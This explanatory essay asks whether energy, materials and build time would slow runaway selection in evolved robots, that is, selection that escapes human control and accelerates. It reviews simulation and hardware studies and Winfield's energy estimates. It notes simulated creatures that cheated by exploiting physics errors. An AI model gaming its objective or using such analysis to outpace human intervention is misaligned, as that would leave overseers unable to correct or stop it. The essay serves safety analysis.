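# Do Energy, Materials and Build Time Limit Runaway Selection in Robots and Other Embodied AI?

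## What sets the speed of selection in physical machines

An embodied AI system acts through a physical body, such as a robot. Engineers design most robots directly, but since the 1990s researchers in evolutionary robotics have also evolved them. A program generates a population of candidate robots, scores each one on a task, discards the poor performers, makes altered copies of the good ones, and repeats the cycle. The great majority of this work has been done only in simulation, and most of it has changed only the controller, the software that drives a robot's body. Eiben (2021), in *Real-World Robot Evolution*, found a handful of systems that had evolved bodies and controllers together and made some use of real hardware. Eiben judged that nobody had yet built a complete system, in which a population of real robots reproduces and evolves in the real world.

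Evolution in hardware is slow largely because every body has to be built, powered, tested and eventually replaced, whereas a simulator can create a body and discard it moments later. Engineers regard these requirements as a nuisance, but they may also be a safeguard. If selection among robots ever slipped out of human control, the time and material needed for each new body might keep it slow enough for people to intervene. How much protection these requirements give depends on which parts of the process they slow down.

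### Variation, heredity and selection

Evolution needs a population whose members differ, offspring that inherit the differences, and some link between the differences and which members reproduce. In a population of a hundred walking robots with different leg lengths, each robot has a genotype, which is its coded specification, and a phenotype, which is the robot a workshop builds from that code. If longer legs make the robots walk faster and a breeder copies the specifications of the ten fastest, the next hundred will have longer legs on average, even if nobody understands why long legs help. Random changes in copying (mutation) and the mixing of two parents' specifications (recombination) supply new differences for the next round.

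Selection can also happen without anyone choosing which robots reproduce. Eiben distinguishes environmental selection from mate selection. Environmental selection happens automatically in the real world, because a robot that breaks down leaves no offspring, while mate selection has to be programmed or carried out by engineers. A breeder who wants a good inspection robot stops when one appears, but open-ended evolution has no fixed goal and keeps producing new forms. Eiben proposes something close to open-ended evolution for seafloors, caves and other planets, where robots would have to adapt without direct human oversight.

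The alternative is directed design, in which an engineer, or an AI system doing the same job, chooses a change because a prediction or reasoning favours it. In practice the two mix. A breeder can reject hopeless specifications before building them, and an engineer can build three versions and keep the best.

### Two ways to run away

Runaway selection is selection that people no longer steer and cannot stop, and that speeds itself up. Both conditions are necessary. Bacteria that double every half hour in a flask are not a runaway as long as a technician can sterilise the flask. A few abandoned robots that rebuild one another at a slow, steady rate are not a runaway either, because they have escaped control but are not accelerating.

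One form of runaway selection is runaway growth in numbers. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) uses "runaway evolution" to mean uncontrolled population growth, and adds that new and unwanted features might emerge along with it. The usual measure of such growth is doubling time, the time a self-expanding population or industry takes to double. With a doubling time of one year, a single machine becomes about a thousand in ten years and about a million in twenty. This growth also depends on closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-copying system can supply. Robots that can print their own frames but have to buy their motors can multiply only as fast as they can get motors.

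A population's traits can undergo runaway selection even if the population doesn't grow. Suppose a fleet of ten thousand delivery robots replaces each wrecked robot with one new one. Selection changes the design slightly with each replacement, and the improved robots also work in the workshop, so each round of changes comes sooner than the last. The owners may then lose control of what the fleet becomes. This kind of runaway is harder to limit physically than growth in numbers, because twice as many robots need roughly twice the metal and power, whereas a redesigned robot may need no more of either than the one it replaces.

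Biologists use "runaway" for a form of sexual selection described by the geneticist Ronald Fisher, a meaning that Eiben and colleagues set aside. In Fisher's process, the same offspring can inherit both an ornament and a preference for it, so that each trait drives the other to extremes. The standard example is the peacock's tail. The process can produce useless features, but it has nothing to do with whether anyone is in control.

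### The time that trials take

A physical trial consists of building one new body and testing it in the real world. Robots whose bodies evolve usually need a period of learning before the test, because mutation and recombination alter both body and controller, and a new robot may have a leg that its inherited software cannot move. Eiben therefore divides a robot's life into construction, infancy and maturity. During infancy the controller improves while the body stays the same, and only a robot that passes an examination at the end of this stage may reproduce.

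Call a facility that turns a genotype into a working robot without human hands a fabricator. If *k* fabricators work side by side, and each sees its robot through learning and testing before it starts on another, then

time for *N* trials = *N* × (build time + learning time + test time) / *k*

With Eiben's rough figure of 12 hours to build a robot, and just over a minute for everything else, a thousand trials run one after another on one fabricator take about 501 days. A well-run workshop would start building the next robot while the last one was still learning to walk. The slowest stage alone would then set the pace, and money would be best spent on extra stations for that stage.

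Dividing by *k* accounts for how additional fabricators raise throughput, the number of physical trials completed per unit of time. The speed of selection also depends on generation time, which is the time from a parent design to tested offspring that are ready for selection themselves. Generations must happen in sequence, because a breeder cannot copy the winners of the fifth generation until that generation has been built and tested. However many fabricators there are, generation time can never fall below the time needed for one build, one period of learning and one test.

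If a complete trial takes one day, breeding ten generations of a hundred robots takes 1,000 days with one fabricator, 100 days with ten, and 10 days with a hundred. A thousand fabricators would also take 10 days, because nine hundred would stand idle while each generation finished. Abandoning fixed generations and letting each robot reproduce as soon as it qualifies would avoid waiting for stragglers. But producing a tenth-generation robot would still require ten builds and ten tests in sequence. John Long's project, which evolved swimming robot fish to study the origin of vertebrae, ran into this limit early. People built each new generation by hand, which took days to weeks, and Eiben says this severely limited the number of generations an experiment could have.

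### Change per generation, change per year

Plant and animal breeders have long used a short equation for how far one round of selection moves a trait:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the population they came from. Heritability is the fraction of that gap that shows up in the offspring. If a hundred robots walk at an average of 10 centimetres per second and the ten chosen as parents average 14, the differential is 4 centimetres per second. With a heritability of one half, the next generation averages 12. Heritability is below one because some parents did well thanks to a fresh battery, a smooth patch of floor, or a combination of parts that recombination then broke up.

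Dividing the response per generation by the generation time gives the rate of change over time. In the example, a ten-day generation gives a gain of 0.2 centimetres per second each day, and a one-day generation gives 2. Extra fabricators help much less. They allow larger generations and therefore stricter selection, but the selection differential rises slowly. For a normally distributed trait, the best tenth of a population averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the best hundredth about 2.67. If a breeder who keeps the best tenth builds ten times as many robots and keeps the same number, the response therefore rises by only about half, whereas cutting the generation time to a tenth makes the yearly change ten times as large.

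No breeder can extrapolate such a rate for long, because selection uses up the variation it acts on. Fisher stated in 1930 that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness, so without variation there is no progress. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* shows why this holds for average fitness only under very restrictive conditions. The paper defines the fitness of each type of replicator as its growth rate. Average fitness then changes for two reasons. Fitter types become a larger share of the population, which raises the average at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. Each type's growth rate may also shift as the populations around it change. If robots all drew on one store of motors, for example, the faster copiers would take over and raise the average, while the emptying store would lower every type's growth rate.

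### Bits per generation

Information theory sets another limit on selection, and it applies to any trait. One bit is the information that cuts a set of possibilities in half, so keeping the best half of a population supplies at most one bit, keeping the best quarter at most two, and keeping the best 1 in *m* at most log₂ *m*. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of 16 children of whom 2 survive, which is 1 in 8, or 3 bits. This figure is a maximum because luck also affects which children survive.

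For the ten generations of a hundred robots, with the best ten kept each time, selection can supply at most log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits per generation, which comes to about 33 bits for 1,000 bodies. That is enough to single out one design among ten billion, while picking the best of the same thousand robots in a single contest would supply only 10 bits. It is still very little information, enough to store about four letters of text.

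The calculation also shows a trade-off between robots and time, because getting more bits from each robot takes more generations. Doubling each generation to 200 robots, while still keeping ten, adds one bit per generation. Dividing the original thousand robots into twenty generations of fifty, and keeping the best five each time, doubles the total to 66 bits, but if fabricators are plentiful it also doubles the wait.

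This reasoning predates evolutionary robotics. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (de Vladar and Barton, 2011) traces it to J. B. S. Haldane, who showed that the number of deaths needed to spread a gene variant throughout a population does not depend on how strongly selection favours it. Motoo Kimura then pointed out that this number equals the information gained. In 1995, Robert Worden turned the idea into a general speed limit. According to his restatement in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a species with *n* offspring per mating pair cannot, in the long run, add more than about log₂(*n*/2) bits per generation to the design information expressed in its bodies and behaviour.

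Wild populations fall far below the limit. In Worden's example, a new trait worth 40 bits raises fitness by 20 per cent and evolves in ten steps of 2 per cent each. Each step takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, so the trait evolves at 0.03 bits per generation. A robot breeder who discards nine designs in ten does not have to wait for a 2 per cent advantage to spread. In biology, the number of young a parent can bear usually restricts the strength of selection. A fabricator can make any number of offspring from one genotype, so the restriction for robots is the number of bodies that somebody can afford to build and throw away.

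Researchers disagree about whether the ceiling survives recombination. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay modelled a genome as a string of *G* bits, each good or bad. Fitness was the number of good bits, and the fitter half of the children bred in each generation. The population gained roughly one good bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √*G* with recombination. For example, random genomes of 10,000 bits average 5,000 good bits with a standard deviation of 50, and the better half of them average about 40 above the mean. Mixing the genomes of these survivors restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain nearly as much again.

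Worden calls the additive assumption absurd because enzymes work in chains that fail if any one enzyme fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. He also objects that MacKay's count of good positions in the genome does not measure the design expressed in the organism. De Vladar and Barton nevertheless accept the square-root advantage for sexual populations under this kind of selection, and say that the older argument holds for asexual populations but fails with recombination. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, reached a related conclusion using a different definition of information. He imagined a prisoner who breeds fruit flies to carry a message in their genomes and asked how long the message could be. With recombination, the maximum length grows as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Without it, the maximum grows only as the inverse,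 and a larger population increases it only logarithmically. Watkins's limit concerns how much information selection can maintain against mutation rather than how fast selection can add it, but recombination increases both.

The speed of selection in robots depends a good deal on how separable their parts are. Worden's objection has force where one part is useless without another, as a leg is without a battery. Other features, such as wheel width and camera angle, may well contribute almost independently, as in MacKay's model. Later work in population genetics fits this reading. According to *The “New Synthesis”*, arbitrary interactions between genes make selection less efficient. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a general bound on how much information selection can accumulate per generation, and finds that selection does so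 most efficiently when it acts weakly on each of many positions. So log₂ *m* is a reasonable upper limit for designs that workshops copy with small mutations, but a breeding programme that swaps well-separated modules between parents could exceed it.

### Where the physical limits enter

Energy, materials, the time to build and replace bodies, and the need to test in real time all limit selection in hardware. They affect different parts of the calculations above.

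Build time is the first term in the trial formula and part of every generation. Replacement time, the time needed to replace the bodies in service, is not in the formula because it begins only once a winning design exists. A design that emerges quickly can therefore still spread slowly. For example, a hundred fabricators that each need 12 hours per robot would take 50 days to replace a fleet of ten thousand.

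The other terms, learning time and test time, come from testing, which can severely limit the speed of selection even when no new robots are built. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2007) reports that evolving controllers on existing robots required so many evaluations that running times became unacceptable. Unreliable hardware and poor batteries added to the problem, and an untried controller could damage the robot or injure a bystander. Most researchers moved to simulation, where a minute of walking can be simulated in much less than a minute, but this introduced the reality gap, the difference between a robot's performance in simulation and in the real world. Shortening the real tests is a poor alternative because it makes the results noisier, so selection depends more on luck and heritability falls.

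Energy limits *N*, the number of trials. If each trial consumes 50 kilowatt-hours and the site can draw 10 kilowatts, it can run fewer than five trials a day, regardless of how many fabricators it has. The roboticist Alan Winfield has used this approach to estimate the energy needed to evolve a complex machine. Recharging also lengthens the learning and test times. Materials limit *k*, because building fabricators requires them, and they limit how many robots can exist at once. They constrain runaway growth in numbers most, because a growing population needs new materials, while a fixed population can reuse surviving parts from robots that were not selected. Eiben noted in 2021 that 3D printers could not produce high-quality motors or logic boards, so a robot fabricator had to draw on a store of ready-made ones.

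All four limits restrict how many bodies a workshop can try in a year, or how many can be in service, but they don't limit how much better each new body is than the one before. Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2012 that a useful system needs short reproduction cycles, large improvements per generation, or both. The ceiling on bits likewise covers only the information that enters through the choice of survivors. A test that merely ranks a hundred robots yields a few bits. But from the sensor log of a single fall, a designer may learn that the left knee motor stalled under load, and change only that motor. Simulations and ordinary physics can also supply information before fabrication starts, and designers gain more from this as each body becomes more expensive.

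## Evolution in simulation, where a new body costs almost nothing

A simulated robot's body is only a list of numbers, so computing time replaces nearly all of the build and replacement time. Researchers have evolved simulated robot bodies for more than thirty years, and their results show how fast selection goes when new bodies take so little to make.

### Virtual creatures and printed winners

In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of rigid blocks that could swim, walk, jump or follow a light. Each creature's genotype contained instructions for growing both its body and its controller, so one instruction for a flipper could produce four flippers with the same wiring. Sims typically kept a population of 300 and let the best fifth survive to reproduce. A hundred generations, or about 30,000 designs, took around three hours on a supercomputer with 32 processors.

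The creatures existed only in simulation, and some moved in ways no real machine could copy. If an error in the simulated physics let creatures gain energy from nothing, one that exploited it would eventually win. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents outtakes of creatures that found unexpected ways to cheat.

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) connected this kind of evolution to a 3D printer. Their system, GOLEM, began with 200 robots that had no parts. Mutations added, removed and altered bars, motors and artificial neurons, and the simulator scored each robot by how far it moved. After 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 evaluations, a program turned the winning stick figures into solid parts with ball joints, and the printer made each body in one piece. A person then snapped in the motors.

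The researchers built only the three winners, which took 22, 12 and 18 hours to print, or 52 hours in total. At the same average time per machine, one printer would have needed almost 200 years to make all 100,000 candidates.

The simulation accurately predicted how far only one of the three printed robots would travel. Allowing for the robots' smaller scale, that one travelled 38.4 centimetres against a predicted 38.5. The other two managed 22.5 centimetres against 59.6, and 23.4 against 85.1. They used the gaits that had evolved in simulation, but their limbs slipped because the simulated friction was unrealistic. The robot with the lowest score of the three in simulation was therefore the best on a real floor. When the reality gap changes the ranking of the candidates, running more simulated generations only selects more strongly for the wrong robots. Lipson and Pollack concluded that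 evolution would eventually have to use feedback from the robots' performance in the real world, and some later projects have mixed real and simulated robots in one population.

GOLEM also showed that even simulated bodies take some time to evaluate. When the researchers spread the work over 16 processors, simple robots finished their evaluations sooner than complex ones and so reproduced more quickly. This pushed the population towards simplicity. Making every robot wait for the end of a generation would have prevented this.

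### Ten million bodies

Searches stayed near this size for the next two decades. In *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024) tabulated earlier work, in which the largest population was 1,000 and the longest search covered at most 600,000 designs. In their own runs, they used a population of 10,000 and tested 10 million designs.

Their robots are flat figures built from triangles. Springs form the sides of the triangles, small masses sit at the corners, and some of the springs act as muscles by changing length. The genotype is two bit strings, one recording which triangles are present and the other which springs are muscles. The largest possible body has 453 springs and 168 masses. The controller is a small neural network that receives the position and velocity of every mass and sets the length of every muscle.

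The method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a new robot learns to use its body. It starts with a random controller and hardly moves. The simulator runs it for four seconds and measures *D*, the distance it travels. Every step of the simulated physics is differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a tiny change in any of the controller's weights, *w*, would have changed *D*. It then adjusts all the weights at once in the direction that increases the distance:

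new *w* = old *w* + step size × ∂*D*/∂*w*

After 35 such adjustments, the best distance the robot has reached becomes its fitness. This procedure is gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. (The name comes from minimising an error, which here is the distance with its sign reversed.)

The outer loop is ordinary evolution. Each of the 10,000 robots has one offspring with a randomly altered body, the offspring go through the inner loop, and the program deletes the worst half of the combined 20,000. A run lasts 1,000 generations. Gradients are hard to use in the outer loop because a triangle is either present or absent, with no intermediate state.

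Four Nvidia H100 graphics processors simulated all 10,000 robots at once. The paper doesn't report the total running time, but each run contained about 44 years of simulated practice. Building physical robots would have taken far longer than the practice. One fabricator would have needed nearly 14,000 years to build all 10 million robots at Eiben's rough figure of 12 hours each. Ten thousand fabricators would still have needed about 500 days, because the generations have to follow one another.

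The search was also large enough for selection, in principle, to determine every detail of the body. At one bit per generation, selection could supply up to about 1,000 bits per run, and the whole genotype holds only 739. In the earlier example of a hundred robots bred for ten generations, the limit was 33 bits. The amount selection actually supplied in this search was surely well below the maximum.

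Strgar and colleagues made ten runs, seven on flat ground and three on rugged terrain. In all of them, the best robots travelled further after learning over the generations, while their performance before learning stayed close to zero. Offspring did not inherit their parents' controllers, so the improvement must have come from the bodies, which became easier to learn to control. Two-legged bodies were common on rugged ground, and three- or four-legged bodies on flat ground. Some robots gained distance by growing into tall towers and toppling in the right direction. Once towers had appeared, it was easier to improve by growing slightly taller than by developing a working gait. Recombination slowed progress a little in the two runs that used it, perhaps because the program cut bodies at arbitrary places instead of swapping whole limbs.

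### What happened when researchers built the designs

None of the large designs was built. For the physical test, Strgar and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on a smaller grid, with no more than two muscles per robot, and picked one design they could manufacture. They printed the masses and passive springs in resin and joined two identical copies of the flat design side by side so that the robot could stand. The muscles were metal-alloy springs that lengthen when an electric current heats them and shorten as they cool.

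These muscles were weaker and much slower than the simulated ones, because each had to cool down before its next stroke. Uneven cooling also bent the body sideways, which could not happen in a flat simulation. People switched the muscles on and off by hand to imitate the simulated gait, so the learned controller played no direct part. Even so, the robot moved 0.8 body lengths in five strokes, against 0.6 in simulation. These figures leave out the time per stroke, where the hardware did worst. The robot stopped moving when one muscle was replaced by a passive spring, and it crept backwards when a small weight was added at the front, so the evolved arrangement of muscles clearly mattered.

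Better motors made a large difference. In *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs*, Yu, Matthews and colleagues (2025) started from a ready-made module, two rods joined by a sphere that holds a motor, a battery and a small computer. Two modules can bolt together in 435 ways, and five modules allow about a hundred billion designs. During training, the simulator randomly varied the mass, friction, rod length and joint behaviour, and imitated delays in the wireless link, so that the controller could not depend on one exact version of the physics. The team then assembled three winning designs, which walked over grass, gravel, sand, mud and tree roots with no further training, although the simulated ground had been flat.

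Sam Kriegman, who led the work, calls these the first robots to go outdoors after evolving in a computer. Northwestern Engineering's *Evolved Robots Are Born to Run and Refuse to Die* (2026) describes a search by mutation, breeding and selection. The 2025 version of the study instead used Bayesian optimisation, which is closer to directed design than to evolution because it fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose which design to try next.

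Modules also reduce the build time and materials needed for each physical trial, though somebody still has to make the modules. A person can assemble a new body with a screwdriver and some bolts, then reuse its parts in the next one. The robots cannot yet rearrange or copy themselves.

This evidence on transfer comes from very few machines. GOLEM produced three, the 2024 study one, and the modular project three, plus a fourth that people designed. Fewer than a quarter of the earlier searches in Strgar and colleagues' table led to any physical robot. Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them*, an account of a 2014 conference keynote, calls this habit very odd, given how much a robot's shape matters to its job. The researchers also chose which designs to build, so the success rate among all the simulated winners could be much lower. The record does support the claim that the reality gap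 for walking has narrowed a good deal since 2000, when two of three printed robots covered less than 40 per cent of the predicted distance.

### Ten attempts in place of a million

A simulator can also reduce the number of bodies needed by making better use of each one. Evolution uses only a robot's overall score, which doesn't show which part was at fault. In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) instead applied gradient descent to the body itself.

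The simulation began with a soft rectangular sheet, 20 by 14 centimetres, with 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle placed at random. After simulating about one second of movement, the program worked backwards from the robot's speed to calculate which way to move each hole and patch, and whether to enlarge or shrink each hole. A single test thus gave a direction of change for 320 numbers. The program changed them all at once and repeated the process nine times.

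The starting design barely moved, but the tenth design covered half a body length per second, and the whole process took less than 30 seconds on a laptop. Another 99 random starting points led to similar results, and the average over all 100 trials was 0.45 body lengths per second. Random samples of ten designs hardly moved. Most of the final bodies had two or three legs, which nobody had specified. Earlier projects that built automatically designed robots had usually simulated thousands or millions of candidates first.

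Building the robot took much longer than designing it. The team printed moulds, cast the robot in two silicone halves and glued them together. Curing alone took more than two and a half hours. Compressed air drove the muscles. The robot moved significantly further than one cast from one of the random designs, but conditions were favourable because the researchers had covered the floor with cornstarch to match the simulated friction, and rails kept the robot on a straight path. The test compared one optimised body with one random body, so it shows that this design kept its advantage in hardware, but not how often others would.

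Gradient descent has limits that evolution avoids. It moves towards the nearest good design and can miss a much better one elsewhere. It also requires features that can change smoothly, such as the size of a hole, but a motor or gearbox is either present or absent. For this reason Strgar and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 study, went back to evolution to design the body and kept gradient descent for the controller.

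Training a separate controller for every body then took the most computation. Strgar and Kriegman (2025), in *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining*, replaced the separate controllers with a single neural network, trained on more than 10 million random bodies that each had to cross rough ground towards a light. The training took 56 minutes on eight H100 processors. They could then test each new body without first training a controller for it, and 100 generations of 8,192 offspring each took 17 minutes, or about 800 new bodies per second.

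The speed had a side effect that the paper calls diversity collapse, in which the population filled up with near-copies of bodies that the shared controller already handled well. Briefly retraining the controller on the current population in each generation fixed this and produced better robots. Strgar and Kriegman did not physically build any of the designs, all of which were soft bodies with one kind of sensor and one task.

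Work in 2026 has covered a wider range of tasks and made more use of past results. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) reports evolved robots that handled varied objects more dexterously than robots with human-like layouts. The evolved robots were fixed in place, and both evolution and learning happened entirely in simulation. *When Search Becomes Memory* (2026) describes an AI agent that turns records of past searches into reusable design rules. Rules learned on robots of 5 by 5 cells improved the search for robots of 10 by 10 cells, again only in simulation. *RoboBuilder* (2026) adds video of real robots to a design process run by AI agents.

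Build time limits selection less under directed design, because a method that needs only one or two physical trials depends far less on fabrication speed than one that needs thousands. In the 2023 study, building the robot took hundreds of times longer than designing it on a laptop, but this delayed the result by only a few hours because just one optimised robot had to be built.

### Why cheap bodies have not brought steady progress

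Simulated robots have not become steadily more complex, despite an exponential rise in computing power. Strgar and colleagues describe a "long period of stasis". In 1994 evolved robots had about a dozen moving parts and came from populations of a few hundred, and studies thirty years later looked much the same. Most of these studies built no physical robots, so slow fabrication cannot explain the lack of progress.

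Software without bodies has had similar trouble. Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray began in 1989, is a virtual computer populated by programs that copy themselves. *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* explains that each program copies itself byte by byte into another part of memory, and the number of programs doubles in each generation. When they fill the memory, a routine called the reaper deletes some of them to make room. Tierra had no set goal, and parasites soon evolved that used other programs' copying code, but major novelties then became rare. POET, a system from 2019, invents obstacle courses together with simulated walkers that learn to cross them, so that the challenge keeps changing. In its original form, however, it could combine only the few kinds of obstacle its programmers had listed, such as gaps and stumps. Both systems could run short of new things to select even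 though each generation required very few resources.

One reply is that past searches were too small. Strgar and colleagues blame the simulators, which tested robots one body part at a time and provided no gradients, so researchers who trained each controller properly could test only a few thousand designs. Their study is the best available test of this explanation, and it gives only partial support. It tested over 16 times as many designs as the largest earlier search, and the robots learned to walk better but did not become more complex. On flat ground, the average robot shrank from 176 springs in the first generation to 63 in the last, and the largest from 363 to 84, although the share of springs that were muscles rose from about half to nearly three quarters. Strgar and colleagues say the runs seemed to be converging on specialised bodies suited to a simple, unchanging world.

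Another reply is that the searches were badly designed. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Phenotypic complexity and evolvability in evolving robots*, evolved soft robots made of springs and compared two mutation rules. The standard rule made adding, deleting and altering a spring equally likely, while the other made half of all mutations additions. With the same amount of simulation, the second rule produced larger robots that travelled further. Milano and Nolfi explain that simple bodies survive random changes better and so do better in the short run, but fewer changes can improve them. In their data, mutations were more likely to help larger robots. They suggest that this preference for simplicity held the field back for 25 years, and it may also have contributed to the shrinking bodies of the 2024 runs.

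Mertan and Cheney (2025), in *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, found a more basic fault. Three standard algorithms that change bodies and controllers together usually missed the best bodies, even in a design space small enough to search completely. The space consisted of flat robots of up to nine cells in four materials, and Mertan and Cheney trained controllers for all 1,305,840 workable bodies to estimate how good each could be. They then ran each algorithm 100 times for 10,000 generations and counted a run as successful if it found one of the 308 bodies in the top 30 per cent of the range of scores. The algorithms succeeded in 17, 22 and 13 runs. Many of the other runs ended on a body that a change to a single cell would have improved.

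The algorithms failed because they judged new bodies too early. An offspring with an altered body inherited a controller tuned to its parent's body, moved badly at first, and usually lost its place before its controller could adapt. One of the three algorithms gives new bodies extra protection for this reason. It had the fewest successful runs but also found the best robot. When Mertan and Cheney supplied each body's true potential, evolution consistently found near-optimal designs with about a twentieth of the evaluations. Measuring that potential across the whole design space had taken billions of simulated tests. But the experiment shows that the space itself was easy to search and that poor estimates of each body's potential caused the failures.

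So the reply is strong, and it matters for safety. Weak search has slowed simulated evolution for decades, but a change of software can remove that limit, unlike the time needed to build a robot. In the 2025 study, adding a short round of retraining to each generation prevented diversity from collapsing and produced a better population. Nobody has yet shown that such repairs lead to open-ended evolution, and robots in an unchanging world may still run out of useful changes however good the search becomes. Even so, past stagnation is little reason to expect that a search designed by more capable AI systems would stagnate too.

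Some of the repairs would be much harder to make in hardware than in simulation. The obvious way to avoid judging a body too early is to train its controller fully before selection, as in the inner loop of the 2024 study and the infancy stage that Eiben proposes for real robots. Even this doesn't always work. For two of the five best bodies in Mertan and Cheney's map, training from scratch was unlikely to match a controller that had evolved through a series of earlier bodies. Full training in a simulator takes more computing, which extra processors can supply, but a physical robot has to practise in real time unless most of the learning can happen in simulation before the robot is built.

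## An estimate of the energy needed to evolve complex machines

Extra processors speed up simulated evolution, but they need electricity. In 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield argued that the electricity required would by itself prevent artificial evolution from producing human-level AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that once artificial evolution produced an AI system, people would soon be able to produce a more capable one by improving the algorithm and extending the process. If Winfield was right, energy would prevent this even in a simulator, where nobody has to build physical machines.

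### Generations, population and energy per test

Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, gave the energy needed for an evolutionary search as

*E* = *g* × *p* × *e*

where *g* is the number of generations, *p* is the size of the population, and *e* is the energy needed to simulate and test one individual. His example was a robot controller with about 100 artificial neurons. A workstation might test 100 individuals in each of 1,000 generations in about 10 hours, using about 9,000 kilojoules, or 2.5 kilowatt-hours. That is the total for 100,000 tests, so a single test takes about 90 joules and a third of a second of computing.

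Evolving bodies as well can take far more energy. Winfield pointed to simulations by Auerbach and Bongard that used 100 years of processor time to evolve the shapes of virtual machines for crossing icy ridges. If each processor drew 100 watts, the simulations used about 35,000 times as much energy as his own example.

Winfield estimated *e* for a human-level individual by scaling it up with brain size. He treated his small controller as roughly comparable to the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons). A human has about 85 billion neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Kleiber's law relates an animal's mass to its energy use, and Winfield supposed that a similar law might relate the complexity of an artificial brain to the energy needed to simulate it. On that basis, one human-level individual would need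 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times as much energy as a worm-level one. He thought this was probably too low, because more complex creatures take longer to test.

In a blog post about the paper, *Estimating the energy cost of evolution* (2014), he put the energy for one human-level individual at 10¹⁴ kilojoules, or 0.1 exajoules (1 EJ is 10¹⁸ joules). He then multiplied this by a million to cover the individuals, the generations, the other species that would have to evolve alongside, and the many runs that would fail. He called this factor very optimistic. The total came to 100,000 EJ, or about 200 years of world energy use at the 2010 rate of 539 EJ a year.

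The blog post does not show how Winfield got the 0.1 EJ, and it doesn't follow from his other figures. Multiplying 90 joules by 10¹⁰ to 10¹² gives only 10⁹ to 10¹¹ kilojoules, but multiplying 9,000 kilojoules by 10¹⁰ gives about 10¹⁴ kilojoules, or 0.1 EJ. Winfield therefore seems to have used the energy of the whole run as the energy of one individual, and then multiplied by the population and the generations a second time. Starting from 90 joules lowers the total to between 0.9 and 90 EJ, which the world used in between 15 hours and two months in 2010.

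The smaller total isn't necessarily more accurate. A factor of a million is a modest allowance when the worm-level example already needed 100,000 tests. Each of those tests also took only a third of a second of computing, which seems too short to recognise human-level intelligence, given that children learn for years. If the tests had to be between 1,000 and 100,000 times as long, the total would return to roughly 100,000 EJ. The estimate therefore ranges from hours to centuries of world energy use, largely because nobody knows how long a test has to last, and that range is too wide to rule evolution out.

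### The energy used by natural evolution

Winfield also estimated how much energy natural evolution used to produce humans. For an upper bound, he counted all the sunlight living things have ever captured. Photosynthesis now stores about 3,000 EJ a year in plants and other organisms, roughly half of it in the sea. He applied the full rate to the last 390 million years and the rate for the sea alone to the 3 billion years before that, and got a total of 5.7 × 10¹² EJ.

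For a lower bound, he counted only the direct ancestors of humans, in seven stages from single cells to hominids. For each stage, he multiplied the energy an individual uses before reproducing by the number of generations and the population size. He got a total of about 8,000 EJ, but he made a tenfold error in every stage, and the correct total from his inputs is about 800 EJ. For hominids, 46,537,500 kilojoules × 400,000 generations × 1,000 individuals is 18.6 EJ, but the paper gives 186.15 EJ.

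| Stage | Energy per life up to reproduction (kJ) | Generations | Population | Published total (EJ) | Recalculated (EJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hominids | 46,537,500 | 400,000 | 1,000 | 186.15 | 18.6 |
| Primates | 7,300,000 | 4 million | 1,000 | 292 | 29.2 |
| Mammals | 73,000 | 750 million | 10,000 | 5,475 | 547.5 |
| Land vertebrates | 36,500 | 200 million | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Sea vertebrates | 36,500 | 200 million | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
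| Multi-celled organisms | 3,650 | 100 million | 100,000 | 365 | 36.5 |
| Single-celled organisms | 0.0001 | 1.095 trillion | 100 million | 109 | 11 |
| All stages | | | | about 7,900 | about 790 |

The corrected lower bound is about a year and a half of world energy use at the 2010 rate, down from the published figure of about 15 years. The corrected figure is still uncertain. Mammals account for more than two thirds of it, and Winfield admitted that he could do little more than guess at population sizes. He called it a lower bound because it leaves out the plants and insects that human ancestors ate. The upper bound is about seven billion times higher, and Winfield thought nobody could ever know how much of the Earth's life human evolution had required.

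None of this affects the estimate of 100,000 EJ for artificial evolution, which starts from the electricity used by a workstation and the number of synapses in a brain and doesn't use either bound for natural evolution.

### Training an AI system without evolving it

AI companies have since built systems far more capable than any evolved controller, using far less energy than Winfield's total. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours, or about 0.0011 EJ, to train Grok 4, a large language model released in July 2025. Winfield's total is some 90 million times larger. Epoch AI started from 246 million hours of work by H100 processors, at up to 700 watts each, then allowed for other equipment, cooling, and chips running below full power. The number of hours is uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague.

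The comparison makes training look a little more efficient than it is, because it counts only the final run. Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release. The power needed to train a leading model has also been doubling every year. Allowing a hundred times as much energy for all this would still leave a gap of a factor of almost a million.

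Training needs so much less energy because it learns more from each attempt than evolution does. A language model learns by gradient descent, like the controllers of Strgar and colleagues' robots, but it has billions of weights, so each step makes billions of small corrections. It also learns from human-written text, so it starts with knowledge that took people a very long time to accumulate. Training has no *g* or *p*, so *E* = *gpe* does not describe it.

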